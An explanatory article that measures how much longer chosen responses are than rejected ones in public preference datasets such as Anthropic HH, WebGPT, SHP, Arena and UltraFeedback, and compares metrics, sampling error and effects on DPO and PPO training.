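# How much longer chosen responses are than rejected ones in public preference datasets

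## What the length skew is and how it is measured

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two responses, one of which a rater preferred. The preferred response is called *chosen* and the other *rejected*, and the prompt and its two responses together form a *preference pair*. The rater may be a hired worker, a volunteer, the voters on a website or an AI system. Developers use these pairs to teach language models what kind of answer people want. Several large collections are public, including Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dialogues, the WebGPT comparisons of long answers to questions, Stack Exchange answers ranked by user votes, and UltraFeedback, which a language model scored.

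A *length skew* is a systematic difference in length between chosen and rejected responses, in either direction. In many public preference datasets, the chosen response tends to be longer. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) reports that users chose the shorter response, by character count, in 40.3% of about 155,000 comparisons from Arena, a site where visitors judge chatbots' answers side by side.

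### What the pairs train

Many developers first use the pairs to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison, turns two scores into a probability. In the form that Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, use, the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

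$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

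$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

over all pairs, with $y^+$ the chosen and $y^-$ the rejected response. The developer then trains a language model to write responses that score highly.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. As Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, DPO keeps the same loss and replaces the score with

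$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy, usually the model as it stood beforehand, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the one may drift from the other. The language model learns from the pairs directly.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, not on why the rater preferred one response. If chosen responses are usually longer, a model can reduce its loss by scoring longer responses higher, even if no rater cared about length.

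### Skew in the data and preference in the rater

A length skew is a property of a dataset, whereas a *length preference* is a rater's tendency to favour a response because it is longer, with its content held fixed. The literature often conflates the two. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, reports that winning responses are systematically longer than losing ones and takes this to indicate "a verbosity bias in pairwise preference". Singhal and colleagues use "length bias" for any dataset in which the longer response wins more than half the time. In both cases, the observation is a skew, which can arise even if no rater prefers longer responses.

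Chosen responses can be longer even when raters have no preference for length itself. A response that covers more of the question usually needs more words, so raters who reward coverage will tend to choose longer responses. The skew can also come from the models that wrote the responses. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, the chosen responses come largely from proprietary models and the rejected ones mostly from smaller models, and the rejected responses are more often short. If stronger models also write longer responses, such data would be skewed even if raters judged only correctness. Raters who do prefer length can also produce data with no skew, because their preference doesn't show in pairs of equal length and may be hidden if the longer responses happen to be worse.

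In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared pieces of legal work that a language model had written to three levels of quality. The better piece was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, and the lawyers picked the better piece 66.9% of the time. Because the better piece was almost always longer, their choices could reflect a preference for quality, for length, or for both. The team then took 300 comparisons involving the top level of quality, left the top-level piece unchanged, and had the model rewrite the weaker piece to be longer. The top-level piece had won 70.3% of these comparisons before the rewrite and won 43.7% afterwards. Something that comes with length clearly affected the lawyers' choices. Yang and colleagues decline to call the whole drop a length bias, because a longer draft may contain more useful analysis and rewriting may change quality as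 well as length.

Researchers who want to measure the rater need a different instrument from those who want to measure the data. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) splits a benchmark with known right answers into pairs where the longer answer is the preferred one and pairs where the shorter is, and takes the difference in a judge's accuracy:

$$\text{LB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{longer is preferred}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{shorter is preferred}}.$$

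A judge that always picks the longer answer gets everything right in one half and everything wrong in the other, so its LB is 1. A judge that ignores length should score near 0 however lopsided the benchmark is, provided the two halves are equally hard. Because a plain correlation can mix several features together, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite responses so that the two in a pair differ mainly in one feature.

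Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) write in *Feedback Forensics* that human feedback "encourages" a trait such as verbosity, but they specify that they mean only a correlation and make no claim about cause or what annotators intended. Driss and colleagues also say that their count does not establish whether length caused the preferences.

### Four measures

For each pair $i$ of the $n$ pairs in a dataset, the *length gap* is $g_i = \ell(y_i^+) - \ell(y_i^-)$, where $\ell(y)$ is the length of response $y$, $y_i^+$ is the chosen response and $y_i^-$ is the rejected one. The gap is positive when the chosen response is longer.

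**The mean length gap** is

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i,$$

which equals the average chosen length minus the average rejected length. It comes in a concrete unit and is easy to compute. Its weakness is that a few very long responses can dominate it. Response lengths usually have a long upper tail, so a median beside the mean is a useful check. Park and colleagues give means, medians and standard deviations, and note that they have left the long tails in.

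**The longer-chosen rate** is the share of pairs in which the chosen response is the longer one:

$$p = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : g_i > 0\}.$$

The longer-chosen rate is also the accuracy of the simplest *length-only rule*, a classifier that always picks the longer response. A value of 50% means that the rule does no better than chance, at least when there are no ties. The rate ignores how much the lengths differ, so a pair that differs by one token counts as much as one that differs by a thousand. The web app of Feedback Forensics, an open-source toolkit, lists this rate and the average lengths of preferred and rejected texts among its basic statistics. The toolkit also rescales accuracies to $\kappa = 2(\text{accuracy} - 0.5)$, so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. On that scale, a longer-chosen rate of 60% is 0.2, which gives a better sense of how much of the labelling length alone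 can explain.

**The correlation of length with the label** takes each pair as responses A and B in arbitrary order, and correlates the difference $\ell(A) - \ell(B)$ with a label that is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 otherwise. Bharadwaj and colleagues use this measure under its textbook name, the point-biserial correlation. If every pair enters once in each order, it reduces to

$$r = \frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i^2}}.$$

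The correlation has no unit, so it can be compared between datasets of short and long responses, but it doesn't show the length difference in words. Large gaps also carry extra weight, as they do in the mean. What a published correlation measures depends on the pairs used to calculate it. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an average of −0.12 for human labels, but this average combines five features, including jargon and vagueness, over artificially rewritten pairs, so it does not measure length skew in any natural dataset.

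**The slope of a logistic regression** models the probability of choosing A as

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1[\ell(A) - \ell(B)]\big).$$

Each extra token changes the odds of A being chosen by a factor of $e^{\beta_1}$. The intercept is useful when A and B are two named systems, since $\sigma(\beta_0)$ then estimates how often A would win at equal length. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) uses the intercept this way, with length measured in characters. In a general preference dataset, the order of A and B is arbitrary, so the intercept should be zero and only the slope is informative. If the chosen response is always in position A, the label never varies and the model cannot be estimated with an intercept.

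Some analysts prefer a ratio to a difference because they reasonably expect twenty extra words to matter more in a thirty-word reply than in a thousand-word one. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) regresses the label on the length of one system's response divided by the length of the other's. A raw ratio is asymmetric, since doubling a response's length moves it from 1 to 2 while halving the length moves it only to 0.5. Taking the logarithm makes the two changes equal in size. The paper describes its adjustment as imperfect because it assumes that the regression has learned the true relationship between length and preference.

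That assumption can fail. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and AI raters in several languages, found that the longer answer's share of wins rose with the difference in length and then fell once the difference passed 100 words, a pattern that a single slope cannot describe. In the original *JudgmentBench* comparisons, the lawyers picked the better (and nearly always longer) piece in 64.0% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest word gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest, with slightly higher rates in the two middle quarters. Which piece was longer may have mattered there, and the size of the gap hardly at all, in which case the slope would be close to zero despite a marked skew.

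### The measures on five pairs

The four measures of skew can differ in direction, as five invented pairs show. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Length gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| 2 | 80 | 70 | +10 |
| 3 | 100 | 90 | +10 |
| 4 | 55 | 50 | +5 |
| 5 | 40 | 140 | −100 |

Chosen responses average 67 tokens and rejected ones 80, so the mean length gap is −13 tokens. But the chosen response is longer in four out of five pairs, a longer-chosen rate of 80%, and the median gap is +10 tokens.

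The correlation is negative, like the mean gap. The average squared gap is 2,065, so $r = -13/\sqrt{2065}$, or about −0.29. A logistic regression without an intercept gives a slope of about −0.015 per token, so ten extra tokens lower the odds of being chosen by about 14%. The mean gap, correlation and slope are negative only because of the fifth pair. Without it, the mean gap is +8.75, the rate is 100% and the correlation is 0.97. The logistic regression then has no finite slope, because the longer response is chosen in every remaining pair.

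A cruder method ignores the pairing and correlates the length of each of the ten responses with its label, which gives −0.23. Pooling responses across prompts weakens the correlation because some prompts call for longer answers than others. In a paper, "the correlation between length and preference" may refer to either calculation.

Chosen responses can be shorter on average even in a dataset where the longer response is chosen in most pairs. The mean gap and the longer-chosen rate should be reported together, and a claim that a dataset "prefers longer responses" is hard to assess without knowing which measure it is based on.

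### Choices that change a figure

Response length can be measured in tokens, words or characters. Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces. *Long-form RewardBench* names its tokenizer (o200k_base), so its counts can be reproduced. Word counts made by splitting on spaces work poorly for code and for languages written without spaces. Character counts avoid both problems but give long words more weight than short ones. The unit often has little effect on the longer-chosen rate, because changing it can reverse which response is longer only when the two are close in length. Driss and colleagues found that the chosen response was shorter 40.3% of the time when measured in characters and 40.1% when measured in words.

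Many HH pairs are conversations of several turns in which the two versions share everything up to the last reply, so an analyst can measure either that reply or the whole transcript. Park and colleagues report mean lengths of 79.6 tokens for preferred HH responses and 75.7 for dispreferred ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports 956 and 940 characters for the same dataset. Eighty tokens of English is roughly 350 characters, so the character figures probably include the shared conversation, as the paper's sample rows do. Shared text adds the same amount to both lengths, so it doesn't change the absolute gap, which is 3.9 tokens in one paper and a similar 16 characters, or 2.87 words, in the other. It does shrink the relative gap, which is about 5% in the token figures and under 2% in the character figures, and it would likewise shrink the effect estimated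 by any regression on length ratios.

Identifying which text is the response can take care. Driss and colleagues identified responses by their position in the conversation, because some of the science and coding data they used stores responses under the user's tag. When a model had several turns, they added up the lengths of all of them instead of measuring only the last reply.

The longer-chosen rate depends on how pairs of equal length are counted. Suppose that in 100 pairs the longer response wins 50, the shorter wins 40, and 10 pairs are tied in length. The rate is 50% if the ties stay in the denominator, 55.6% if they are dropped, and 55% if each counts as half a success. Driss and colleagues keep ties in and find that the shorter response was chosen in 40.3% of pairs, so the longer one was chosen in at most 59.7%. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) removes near-ties as well, dropping every pair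 whose lengths in words are within about 15% of each other. That removes 365 of the 1,500 pairs it drew from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and 169 of 350 from JudgeBench, a test set for AI judges. The remaining pairs are those where the difference in length could plausibly have been noticeable, so the result is not a rate for the whole dataset.

Training code usually cuts texts at a maximum length, so two responses that both exceed the limit have the same length during training, even if their lengths differ in the released file. Driss and colleagues measured length before truncation and trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens, so their measurements describe the dataset and may differ from the lengths the model was trained on.

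Oprea and Bâra count 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs in HH, which mixes comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness. A length gap measured on one part of a dataset may not hold for another. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) describes a dataset of personal preferences in which the length gap is close to zero overall, but the preferences in the part built around AI professors clearly lean towards longer responses.

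Filtering can even reverse the skew. Driss and colleagues used several methods to score the Arena pairs for their usefulness in training on science, mathematics and coding, and kept only the best-scoring tenth. With one method, TracIn, the chosen response was shorter in 80.6% of the remaining pairs, compared with 39.9% of a random tenth. The skew measured in a "cleaned" release may therefore differ greatly from that in the original.

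### Sampling error

A longer-chosen rate from $n$ independent pairs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is largest near $p = 0.5$, where it is about 0.36 percentage points for 19,600 pairs, the size that Singhal and colleagues give for WebGPT comparisons, and about 1 point for a test split of 2,354 pairs. The usual 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so a measured rate of 51% would be distinguishable from an even split in the larger set but not in the smaller. *JEV-as-a-Judge* has 181 JudgeBench pairs left after removing near-ties, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points, so a modest skew could easily go undetected. The Wilson interval, which *Towards Spec Learning* uses for its win rates, is better than the usual interval when the sample is small or the rate is close to 0 or 100%.

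The formula treats pairs as independent, but often they are not. In *Long-form RewardBench* each chosen response is paired with three rejected ones, so one unusually long chosen response can add three pairs to the count. Judgements by the same person also resemble each other. Yang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling their 12 annotators rather than individual judgements, which gave a 95% interval of 11.3 to 41.1 points for their drop of 26.7 points. Treating the 300 judgements as independent would have given a margin of at most 10 points either way.

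## Datasets labelled by people or by votes: the measured differences

Chosen responses are modestly longer than rejected ones in every dataset labelled by people or by votes that has a published figure. The average gap is about four tokens in Anthropic's HH dialogues and about three in a collection of Reddit summaries. In datasets where researchers instead counted how often the longer response was chosen, it was chosen in roughly 56% to 62% of pairs.

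The older files no longer change, so a 2023 count of the WebGPT comparisons is still accurate. The published counts for HH use different units and cover different parts of the file.

### Anthropic HH

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports that raters for HH chose the more informative and honest reply in the helpfulness part and the safer reply in the harmlessness part.

Park and colleagues published average lengths for the two parts combined in 2024. Chosen replies have a mean of 79.6 tokens and a median of 57, compared with 75.7 and 51 for rejected replies. The standard deviations are 74.0 and 73.3 tokens, so the 3.9-token gap between the means is about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

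The 3.9-token gap in HH is too large to be sampling noise. Park and colleagues' table doesn't give the number of pairs behind the averages, but the conclusion holds for either of HH's two files. If the lengths of the two replies in a pair were unrelated, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 104 tokens, and its average would have a standard error of 0.26 tokens over the 160,800 training pairs or 1.1 tokens over the 8,550 test pairs. The average gap is at least three standard errors from zero in both cases. If replies to the same prompt tend to be long or short together, as seems likely, the standard errors are even smaller.

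In April 2026, Oprea and Bâra measured HH in characters. Chosen texts had a mean of 956 and a median of 739, while rejected texts had a mean of 940 and a median of 716. As noted earlier, these figures probably include the conversation shared by both texts. The longest text, at 10,991 characters or roughly 2,500 tokens, is further evidence of this, since a single reply of that length would be more than thirty standard deviations above the mean that Park and colleagues found.

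Including the shared conversation in the word count can make the relative difference in length much smaller. In one sample pair from Oprea and Bâra's paper, a user and the assistant discuss drinking for about 130 words before the last reply. The chosen reply has 50 words and the rejected one 20, so the chosen reply is two and a half times as long. With the conversation included, the chosen text is only about 20% longer.

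Oprea and Bâra's mean gap of 2.87 words is about 3.8 tokens, by the usual rule of thumb that three English words make about four tokens. That is almost the same as the earlier 3.9, so the 2026 figures are best read as confirming the 2024 ones in another unit.

Oprea and Bâra also plot the length gap for individual pairs and call the typical difference minimal. Most gaps are near zero, but a few are very large in either direction.

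#### The helpful and harmless parts

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) and *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) each report 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. That total is only a little over half of the 160,800 training pairs in the current file, so figures for "HH" may describe quite different selections of the data.

Figures on how often the longer reply was chosen are available for one part, the helpful-base subset, which has about 44,000 training pairs and 2,354 test pairs. In an April 2024 count, the longer reply was chosen in 58.9% of the test pairs (95% interval roughly 57% to 61%).

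No separate length figure for the harmlessness part came to light. The overall average doesn't settle even its direction. If the 42,000 harmlessness comparisons make up about 26% of the training pairs, then

$$3.9 \approx 0.26\,\bar g_{\text{harmless}} + 0.74\,\bar g_{\text{rest}},$$

where each $\bar g$ is a mean length gap in tokens. The harmlessness gap would be zero if the rest of the file had a gap of 5.3 tokens, and negative if the rest had a larger one. A safe reply can be a brief refusal, so a reversed skew in this part is quite possible. A direct count would be easy to make, since the file is public.

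#### From averages to a rate

The published averages for the whole of HH come without a longer-chosen rate, but they allow a rough estimate. A common model for lengths treats their logarithm as normally distributed. The longer-chosen rate is then

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(m^+/m^-)}{\sqrt{s_+^2 + s_-^2 - 2\rho s_+ s_-}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $m^+$ and $m^-$ are the median lengths of chosen and rejected replies, $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations of their log lengths, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two log lengths in a pair. Under this model $s^2 = 2\ln(\text{mean}/\text{median})$, so the figures from Park and colleagues give $s_+ = 0.82$ and $s_- = 0.89$.

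The estimate is 53.7% with no correlation within pairs and 55.2% with a correlation of 0.5. To reach the 58.9% of the helpful-base subset, the correlation would have to be about 0.84, which seems high for two separately written replies. Helpful-base is probably more skewed than HH as a whole. The estimate is weak evidence because it depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, but it is a reason not to apply the 58.9% to the whole file.

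### Reddit TL;DR summaries

Each pair in the TL;DR dataset contains two short summaries of a Reddit post, and a human rater marked the better one. Park and colleagues report a mean of 37.9 tokens for chosen summaries and 35.2 for rejected ones, with medians of 36 and 34.

The 2.7-token gap in TL;DR is smaller than the gap in HH, but summaries are short and vary much less in length. Their standard deviations are 13.9 and 13.4 tokens, so the gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, nearly four times the figure for HH. The gap is 7.7% of the rejected length, compared with 5.2% in HH. By the same log-normal estimate, the chosen summary is longer in about 55% to 58% of pairs for correlations between 0 and 0.5. TL;DR therefore probably has the more noticeable skew, despite its smaller gap in tokens.

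Park and colleagues call the skew in both datasets small, but found that models trained on this data with DPO gave answers about twice as long on average, well beyond the lengths of either the chosen or the rejected responses. They sampled 256 answers from each trained model, and the answers were longer on average when the setting $\beta$ let the model drift further from its starting point. A model trained on data with a gap of three or four tokens can therefore lengthen its answers by much more than that. The experiment doesn't show that the gap caused the whole increase, since DPO also changes many other things in the model.

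### WebGPT comparisons

The WebGPT comparisons dataset contains pairs of long answers to open-ended questions, labelled by human annotators. Singhal and colleagues (first released October 2023) report that the answers average 169 tokens and that annotators chose the longer one in 55.7% of pairs.

This is the lowest rate published for any of the datasets here, though it is still well above what chance would produce if the count covers the full dataset. Singhal and colleagues describe their datasets as only slightly imbalanced towards longer outputs.

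Outputs nevertheless grew much longer after training. Singhal and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that trains a language model to earn higher scores from a reward model. With a reward model trained on WebGPT data, average output length rose from 100 to 230 tokens. With one trained on Stack Exchange data, which has a stronger skew, it rose only from 203 to 257. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Stack Exchange outputs were already close to the length limit before training. Still, the strength of a dataset's skew seems to be a poor predictor of how much a model trained on it will lengthen its answers.

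Published averages for chosen and rejected WebGPT answers separately did not turn up, so the size of the typical gap is unknown.

### Votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit

Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer websites where users vote on one another's answers. In the preference dataset built from it, the answer with more upvotes is treated as the chosen one. Singhal and colleagues took 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, with a mean length of 236 tokens, and found that the chosen answer was longer in 59.6% of pairs. The standard error is about 0.16 percentage points, but the rate in the full dataset may differ from the rate in their selection.

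The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) pairs top-level comments on the same Reddit post, and votes determine which comment is preferred. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the posts as coming from 18 subject areas, including anthropology and legal advice. In a count from April 2024, the longer comment was the chosen one in 62.3% of about 18,400 held-out pairs, the highest rate published for a dataset labelled by people or votes.

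The sampling error for SHP is larger than it would be if the pairs were independent, because many pairs come from the same post. The full dataset has 385,563 pairs but only about 43,000 posts, or nearly nine pairs per post. A post with five comments can supply up to ten pairs, and one with twenty comments up to 190, so one long, popular comment can appear as the winner many times. Treating the held-out pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.36 points. Treating each of the roughly 2,100 held-out posts as a single observation gives about one point, and the true error could be higher because the busiest posts supply far more pairs than the rest. Any reasonable correction for this is unlikely to eliminate the 12-point skew, but the 2.7-point difference between SHP and Stack Exchange is less certain.

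*RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports that models trained on SHP showed no meaningful improvement over the starting model after the evaluation was corrected for length. This is consistent with a strong length skew in SHP, but it can't confirm the 62.3% because it concerns the trained models rather than the labels. The result suggests that much of the apparent gain from training on SHP came with longer answers.

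People wrote the texts in both datasets, while a language model wrote the replies in HH. The chosen response is longer in about 60% of pairs in all three, so the skew cannot come entirely from machine-written text. Answers on a public website also differ from paired model outputs in other ways, such as how long each has had to collect votes.

### Arena

The most recent count is from October 2026. Driss and colleagues combined two public Arena releases, nominally of 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons, then kept only single-turn conversations and dropped ties. This left 155,577 pairs, which they call Human-155k.

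The chosen response is shorter by character count in 40.3% of these pairs, so it is longer in at most 59.7%, and in fewer if some pairs are equal in length. If 1% of pairs were equal, the chosen response would be longer in 59.3% of the rest, and if 5% were equal, it would be longer in 57.6%. The true figure is probably near the top of this range because ties are unlikely to be common. Word counts produce ties more readily than character counts, yet switching to words lowers the shorter-chosen share by only 0.2 points.

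The Arena pairs show a skew similar in size to those in HH and WebGPT, but in newer data and with votes from ordinary users instead of hired raters. This suggests that the earlier skew was not just a feature of the early 2020s, when much weaker models wrote the replies. *Inverse Constitutional AI* also lists two earlier Arena releases, of 33,000 and 55,000 comparisons. A search found no published rate for either, so there is no direct way to tell whether the skew on the site has grown or shrunk.

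The 59.7% applies only to the full set. Filtering with TracIn reverses the skew, as described earlier, and Driss and colleagues also tried influence functions and TRAK. In the best-scoring tenth, the chosen response was shorter in 57.2% of pairs with influence functions and 45.3% with TRAK. A tenth of the data is about 15,600 pairs, which gives a standard error of 0.4 points, so even TRAK's result is far from the full set's 40.3%. When they kept nine-tenths of the data, the share was between 40.1% and 41.7% for all three methods.

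### HelpSteer, PRISM and MultiPref

A search found no published figure for the length difference in several newer datasets. One is HelpSteer2-Preference, which contains 7,118 pairs and comes from the chip company Nvidia. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that annotators rated the verbosity of each response on a five-point scale before choosing between the two. The dataset would therefore let researchers compare measured length with perceived wordiness, which few others do.

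That count would cover only pairs with a fairly clear winner, because Wang and colleagues removed the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed most widely, and then the 22% of samples whose average preference rounded to zero. Length could matter more in the discarded close calls, where little else separates the responses, or less if those responses were also similar in length. With 7,118 pairs, the standard error would be about 0.6 percentage points, small enough to detect a skew like the one in WebGPT. The 352 pairs in the validation set would give an error of about 2.7 points, too large for a reliable answer.

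The only evidence for HelpSteer3, the successor to HelpSteer2, is indirect. Driss and colleagues combined its science and coding pairs with mathematics pairs from another collection, and plotted the share of pairs in the mixture whose chosen response was shorter. They give no separate number for HelpSteer3.

PRISM contains 8,011 human preferences, according to *Inverse Constitutional AI*, and concentrates on topics where people's values differ. MultiPref combines votes from experts and non-experts. Findeis and colleagues compared both with general Arena data on many traits, including whether a response is more concise. Their "relevance" score for that trait is 0.79 for PRISM, 0.66 for MultiPref and 0.47 for Arena.

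These scores appear to measure how often conciseness is relevant to a comparison, whichever response the rater chose. A score of 0.79 would mean that the two responses usually differ in conciseness in PRISM, but the choices could be strongly skewed towards longer responses, strongly skewed towards shorter ones, or not skewed at all. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate how often raters chose the longer response. Conciseness also differs from length, because a long answer can be concise if the question demands a lot.

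### The figures side by side

The longer-chosen rates for helpful-base, Stack Exchange and Arena all lie between 58.9% and 59.7%, a difference that the sampling error of helpful-base alone could explain. WebGPT's rate is 3.2 points lower than that of helpful-base, or about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. SHP has the highest rate of the five, though the reservation about repeated comments applies.

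The two vote-derived datasets have somewhat higher rates than the two labelled by recruited annotators. This does not support a general claim about votes, because there are only two datasets of each kind and they also differ in subject and in who wrote the texts. The rate also does not simply rise with response length. WebGPT answers are on average about twice as long as HH replies, but they show a weaker skew than the helpful-base subset.

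The main weakness of these figures is that none of the datasets has both a mean length gap and a longer-chosen rate for the same pairs. These two measures can point in opposite directions, as they did for the five invented pairs in the previous section, and there is no way to check whether they do here. HH comes closest, but its averages cover the whole dataset and its rate covers only one subset.

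In the table, the number of pairs is the size of the whole dataset or the named part, and the date is when the measurement was published. A dash marks a cell with no figure.

| Dataset or part | Labels from | Pairs | Mean length, chosen against rejected | Longer-chosen rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH, last reply | raters | 169,350 | 79.6 against 75.7 tokens | – | 2024 |
| Anthropic HH, probably whole conversation | raters | 169,350 | 956 against 940 characters | – | April 2026 |
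| Anthropic HH, helpful-base, held-out | raters | 2,354 | – | 58.9% | April 2024 |
| Anthropic HH, harmlessness part | raters | about 42,000 | none found | none found | – |
| Reddit TL;DR summaries | raters | – | 37.9 against 35.2 tokens | – | 2024 |
| WebGPT comparisons | raters | 19,600 | – | 55.7% | October 2023 |
| Stack Exchange preferences | votes | 100,000 | – | 59.6% | October 2023 |
| SHP, held-out | votes | about 18,400 | – | 62.3% | April 2024 |
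| Arena Human-155k | site visitors | 155,577 | – | at most 59.7% | October 2026 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | raters | 7,118 | none found | none found | – |
| HelpSteer3 | raters | – | none found | none found | – |
| PRISM | raters | 8,011 | none found | none found | – |
| MultiPref | experts and non-experts | – | none found | none found | – |

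## Datasets labelled or built by AI: the measured differences

Fewer length figures are available for preference data that AI systems labelled or built. A search found only one direct count of how often the longer response is chosen. In the RLCD dataset, it is chosen 63.1% of the time, slightly above the highest rate for human or vote-derived labels. The newer PiKa dataset has published average lengths but no such rate. UltraFeedback, probably the most widely used of the group, has neither figure.

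### UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback contains several responses to each prompt, with scores from a language model. DPO needs pairs, and a release that converts the scores into pairs is called a *binarised* version. Two are in common use. Hugging Face used one to train its open chat model, Zephyr, and the other is a cleaned version from Argilla, which makes data-labelling software. No average lengths or longer-chosen rates were found for either version.

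A length difference measured on Argilla's version of UltraFeedback would not apply to the Zephyr version. *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes Argilla's version as using average ratings and leaving out some problematic prompts, and the Zephyr version as pairing the highest-scoring response with one of the others. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) instead describes UltraFeedback's rejected response as the lowest-scoring one.

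The length gap depends on how the rejected response is picked. Pairing the best of four responses with the worst gives an average gap 1.5 times as large as pairing it with a random one of the other three, if length rises linearly with score and scores are spread symmetrically.

Hu and colleagues plotted the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in 14 public datasets, including two derived from UltraFeedback, and concluded that chosen responses are generally longer. This is the nearest thing to a measurement for UltraFeedback, but they discuss the 14 datasets together and give no averages in the text. The plot therefore suggests that chosen responses in UltraFeedback are longer, but doesn't provide a usable figure for the difference.

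The survey's two UltraFeedback entries may also be the same data. One links to Argilla's cleaned version. The other's description mentions Zephyr, but its link leads to a repository whose name marks it as a copy of Argilla's version. If the two are the same, the survey counts Argilla's version twice and leaves out Zephyr's.

The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tulu 2 models on UltraFeedback with DPO, and Hu and colleagues found that the models' answers were 39% to 45% longer on average after DPO than before. This increase is poor evidence of how much longer UltraFeedback's chosen responses are than its rejected ones, because DPO can lengthen answers greatly even when that difference is small, as it did with HH and TL;DR.

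Both versions are public, so counting would be simple. Qi and colleagues list 61,000 pairs for the version they used, which would give a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

### RLCD

In RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrast distillation), a language model writes one response when prompted for a good answer and another when prompted for a bad one. The first automatically counts as chosen, without a rater. Singhal and colleagues found that the chosen response was longer in 63.1% of the 40,000 helpfulness pairs they used, where responses average 45 tokens.

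The sampling error is about 0.24 points, so the rate is clearly higher than Stack Exchange's 59.6%. It is too close to SHP's 62.3%, which is less certain, to say which is higher.

The helpful-base part of HH is a better comparison for RLCD, because RLCD takes its instructions from HH. Human raters chose the longer reply in 58.9% of helpful-base test pairs, which is 4.2 points lower than the RLCD figure, or about four standard errors. The two datasets have similar prompts but different responses, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of replacing raters with an automatic label.

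The strong length skew in RLCD must come from how the model writes under the two prompts. No one compared the two responses in a pair, so a rater's preference for length cannot have produced it.

RLCD has the strongest skew of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used for PPO training. Average output length grew 59% with RLCD, from 59 to 94 tokens. The proportional increase was much larger with WebGPT, which has the weakest skew.

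### PiKa

Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PiKa*, built a dataset of difficult questions in fields such as medicine and engineering. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions and several candidate answers to each. A reward model from the AI developer Skywork scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response.

Yin and colleagues checked for a length effect on 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. Chosen responses averaged 5,343 characters and rejected ones 4,969. The gap of 374 characters, or about 90 tokens, is more than twenty times the gap in HH, but the responses are also far longer. Chosen responses were 7.5% longer than rejected ones, close to the 7.7% in TL;DR.

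The reward model picked the longest of the five candidates for 30.8% of prompts, about one and a half times the 20% expected if length were irrelevant. With 5,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.65 percentage points, so sampling noise can't explain the excess. Yin and colleagues nevertheless treat 30.8% as low and conclude that length is not the main influence on the scores.

The 30.8% is how often the longest of five responses ranked first, so it shouldn't be compared with the 63.1% for RLCD, which is how often the chosen response was longer than the rejected one.

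Yin and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.31 between length and score, which allows a rough estimate of the missing rate. Suppose that the lengths and scores of the candidates for a prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The longer-chosen rate is then approximately

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho D}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $D$ is the difference between the best and worst scores, in standard deviations. For five candidates $D$ averages 2.33. A correlation of 0.31 gives a rate of about 70%.

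The same model predicts that the longest candidate wins for about 32% of prompts, close to the 30.8% that Yin and colleagues observed. A correlation of about 0.28 fits the observed figure better and implies that the chosen response is longer in 68% of pairs.

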